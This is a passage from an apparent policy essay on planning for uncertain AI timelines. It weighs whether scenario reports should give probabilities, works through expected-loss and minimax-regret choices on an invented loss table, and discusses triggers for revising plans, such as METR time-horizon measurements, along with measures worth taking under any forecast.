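Neither report estimates how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of theirs, and the Government Office for Science considers likelihoods outside the scope of its work.

Probabilities would look more precise than the evidence behind them, which is one reason to leave them out. The OECD's interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions, and a figure such as 22% for accelerating progress would have hidden that. Leaving probabilities out also helps stop planners from ignoring unlikely cases. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11 without first agreeing on the odds. If a report gave Take-Off a 5% chance, a busy department might use that as a reason to skip it.

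Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to. The British scenarios overlap by design, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Each also combines outcomes for six uncertainties. If each outcome had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the full combination would have a 0.7⁶, or about 12%, chance. A reader could easily mistake this for the chance of anything like that scenario, which would be much higher.

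But readers who get no probabilities will supply their own. They may treat all the scenarios as equally likely, which would give the fastest case 25% in the OECD's set of four and 20% in the British set of five. The slow British trajectory would get 40% only because the office wrote two scenarios about it. Or readers may plan for the future they find most comfortable, which Sarma and colleagues warn against.

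Choosing which scenarios to use can involve an unstated judgement about their likelihood. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. For that exercise, it in effect gave the slow trajectory no weight, without having to justify a probability. This is a better mistake than planning only for the easy cases. But if the department had a plan that relied on AI to make up for a staff shortage, the exercise would not test that plan against a future in which AI falls short of expectations.

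Withholding probabilities can also discard information. The OECD's experts said what they expected by 2030, and their answers matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. This appears in the text but not in the scenarios.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the stories without probabilities, but define each trajectory by a dated test and give a range for its probability. For example, a report could put the chance that AI will outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2029 at 5–20%. That range is rough, but a planner can check whether her decision would change anywhere within it.

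### Choosing a plan

Suppose a ministry is preparing for AI that can do most office work. It can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare in stages, starting with the slowest steps and adding the rest as evidence comes in. "Early" means that the AI arrives by the end of 2029, "midway" means the 2030s, and "late" means 2040 or after, including never. The losses are invented and include both the cost of preparing and the harm from being unprepared:

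| Plan | Loss if early | Loss if midway | Loss if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Prepare in stages | 40 | 8 | 4 |

The usual way to choose is by expected loss, which is the average of a plan's losses weighted by their probabilities. If the chances of early, midway and late arrival are 20%, 30% and 50%, the expected loss from preparing in stages is

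$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 4 = 12.4.$$

Waiting gives 26 and preparing now gives 10. Lower is better, so the ministry should prepare now. If the chances are 5%, 25% and 70%, preparing in stages is best, because it gives 6.8 while the other two plans both give 10.

Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. If AI arrives early, the best plan loses 10, so waiting has a regret of 100 − 10 = 90. The rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret:

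| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if midway | Regret if late | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 90 | 12 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare in stages | 30 | 0 | 4 | 30 |

Minimax regret therefore favours preparing now. The rule is useful when people can't agree on probabilities, but because it ignores them, it would favour preparing now even if early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance. Planners who have even a rough idea of the odds should probably take them into account.

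Robust planning is a middle course, in which the ministry looks for a plan that does tolerably well under every forecast it considers defensible. If those forecasts are the two above and everything between them, preparing in stages is never more than 2.4 worse than the best plan and preparing now is never more than 3.2 worse, but waiting can be 16 worse. The ministry can therefore rule out waiting without settling on a forecast, and it loses little if it picks the wrong one of the other two plans.

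### The early case matters more than the median

In this example, moving ten percentage points of probability from late to midway arrival raises the expected loss from staged preparation by 0.4, while moving them from late to early raises it by 3.6. The loss from preparing now is always 10, so the choice depends mostly on the chance of early arrival. If the chance of midway arrival is 25–30%, preparing now becomes the better plan when the chance of early arrival passes about 13 or 14%.

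Two forecasts can therefore have the same median and call for different plans:

| Chances of early, midway, late | Median | Prepare now | Prepare in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 35%, 45% | 2038 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 5%, 50%, 45% | 2038 | 10 | 7.8 |

(The medians assume that the probability is spread evenly over the 2030s.) The ministry's decision would depend on whether the chance of AGI before 2030 is 5% or 20%, but it might not depend on whether the median is 2038 or 2045. The formula for combining sources can also affect the decision. In the earlier example with three forecasts, averaging the probabilities gave a 34% chance by 2030, which is above the ministry's threshold, and averaging the dates gave 9%, which is below it.

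All this assumes that preparing now causes only a small loss. If that loss were above 12.4 instead of 10, staged preparation would have the lower expected loss even with a 20% chance of early arrival. Above 20, minimax regret would also favour staged preparation. Sarma and colleagues give reasons to suspect that people underestimate this loss. Premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevented. They add that if the harm from being unprepared is large enough, the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. A ministry should therefore examine its estimate of the loss from preparing now as critically as its forecast.

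The table also assumes that the ministry's choice doesn't affect when AI arrives. This is reasonable for a small country's health department, but not for a government that can restrict the training of new models. Such a government needs conditional forecasts, which estimate how the dates would change under each policy. Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have often ignored forecasts partly because the forecasts lacked this information.

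### Triggers for revising a plan

A staged plan needs a rule for when to start the next stage. Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The second trigger may already have occurred, depending on how one measures it. According to OpenAI's August figures, agents accounted for 76% of the workdays its research organisation used, but people often had to help with the longer tasks. A ministry that adopts such a trigger should decide in advance which measurement counts and who will judge whether the trigger has occurred.

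The measurements can also change when AI capabilities have not. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, which is more than two months of progress at the latest reported pace. METR (2026) wrote that the revision highlighted how important it is to define the set of tasks being measured, and that even the new set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. A ministry that relies on a single indicator could miss the moment to act because the test has run out of hard tasks.

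A more basic objection is that when progress is fast, a trigger may come too late. Suppose a response takes $T$ months to put in place, the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, and the ministry must be ready when the horizon reaches $L$. It then has to start when the horizon is

$$L \times 2^{-T/d}.$$

Suppose an organization needs 18 months to prepare for AI that can do a task that takes a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, the organization should start preparing when AI can do tasks of about 340 hours, or eight working weeks. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, the organization should start at about 62 hours, a little beyond the level of November 2026. If the organization waited until AI could do three-week projects, it would have 28 months in the slower case but less than 15 in the faster one, which is too short.

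Anthropic's experience suggests that this problem arises in practice. The company had a written threshold for the acceleration of its own research, and it had better data than any outsider. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. A government that waits for published evidence would usually find out even later.

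In the invented example, staged preparation has an average loss of 40 in the early case. Suppose the loss is 15 if the warning comes in time and 65 if it doesn't, with even odds. If early arrival has a 20% chance, staged preparation beats preparing now only if the chance of a timely warning is at least 74%. A ministry that doubts its warning will be that reliable should do more of the work in advance.

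Setting triggers lower gives more time but also causes more false alarms. It is often better to shorten the time needed to respond. A parliament can pass emergency powers and set aside money now, so that a prepared programme can start without further debate when a trigger is met. More frequent reviews help too. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and mention that four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025.

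They also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. These are good reasons not to respond automatically, but a trigger can instead require a decision by a fixed date, with the reasons published. There should also be triggers for relaxing a plan, such as a full year in which time horizons grow much more slowly, because otherwise each alarm adds precautions that nobody removes.

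### Which decisions need a forecast

Some measures are worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues include among these technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to track progress and coordinate with other countries. Defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks is probably another, because the Government Office for Science finds that such attacks could do serious harm even if AI doesn't improve dramatically.

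Other decisions make sense only if AI progress follows a certain timeline. The case for strict safety requirements that take effect next year depends on the possibility that dangerous systems will come soon, while the case for a wait-and-see policy on jobs depends on having time to respond later. A university that opens a five-year programme in a profession AI may soon take over is also making an implicit forecast. In such cases it helps to state the assumption ("this is worth doing only if AI can't do most of this work before 2035") and ask how likely it is to be wrong.

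Many policies can be split into a part that depends on when AI advances arrive and a part that doesn't. In the British scenarios, job losses range from the lowest score to the highest, so it would be hard to justify funding a response to mass unemployment now. But Sarma and colleagues point out that building the capacity for better unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government can build that capacity under any forecast and start the payments when it sees people losing their jobs. For security, the response should follow what AI can do in tests, and planners should assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because a model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it.

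If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of the institutions that Sarma and colleagues recommend would not be ready. That is a reason to begin with measures that work within months, such as hiring people who can test models and arranging access to models before release, while also starting on the slower measures.
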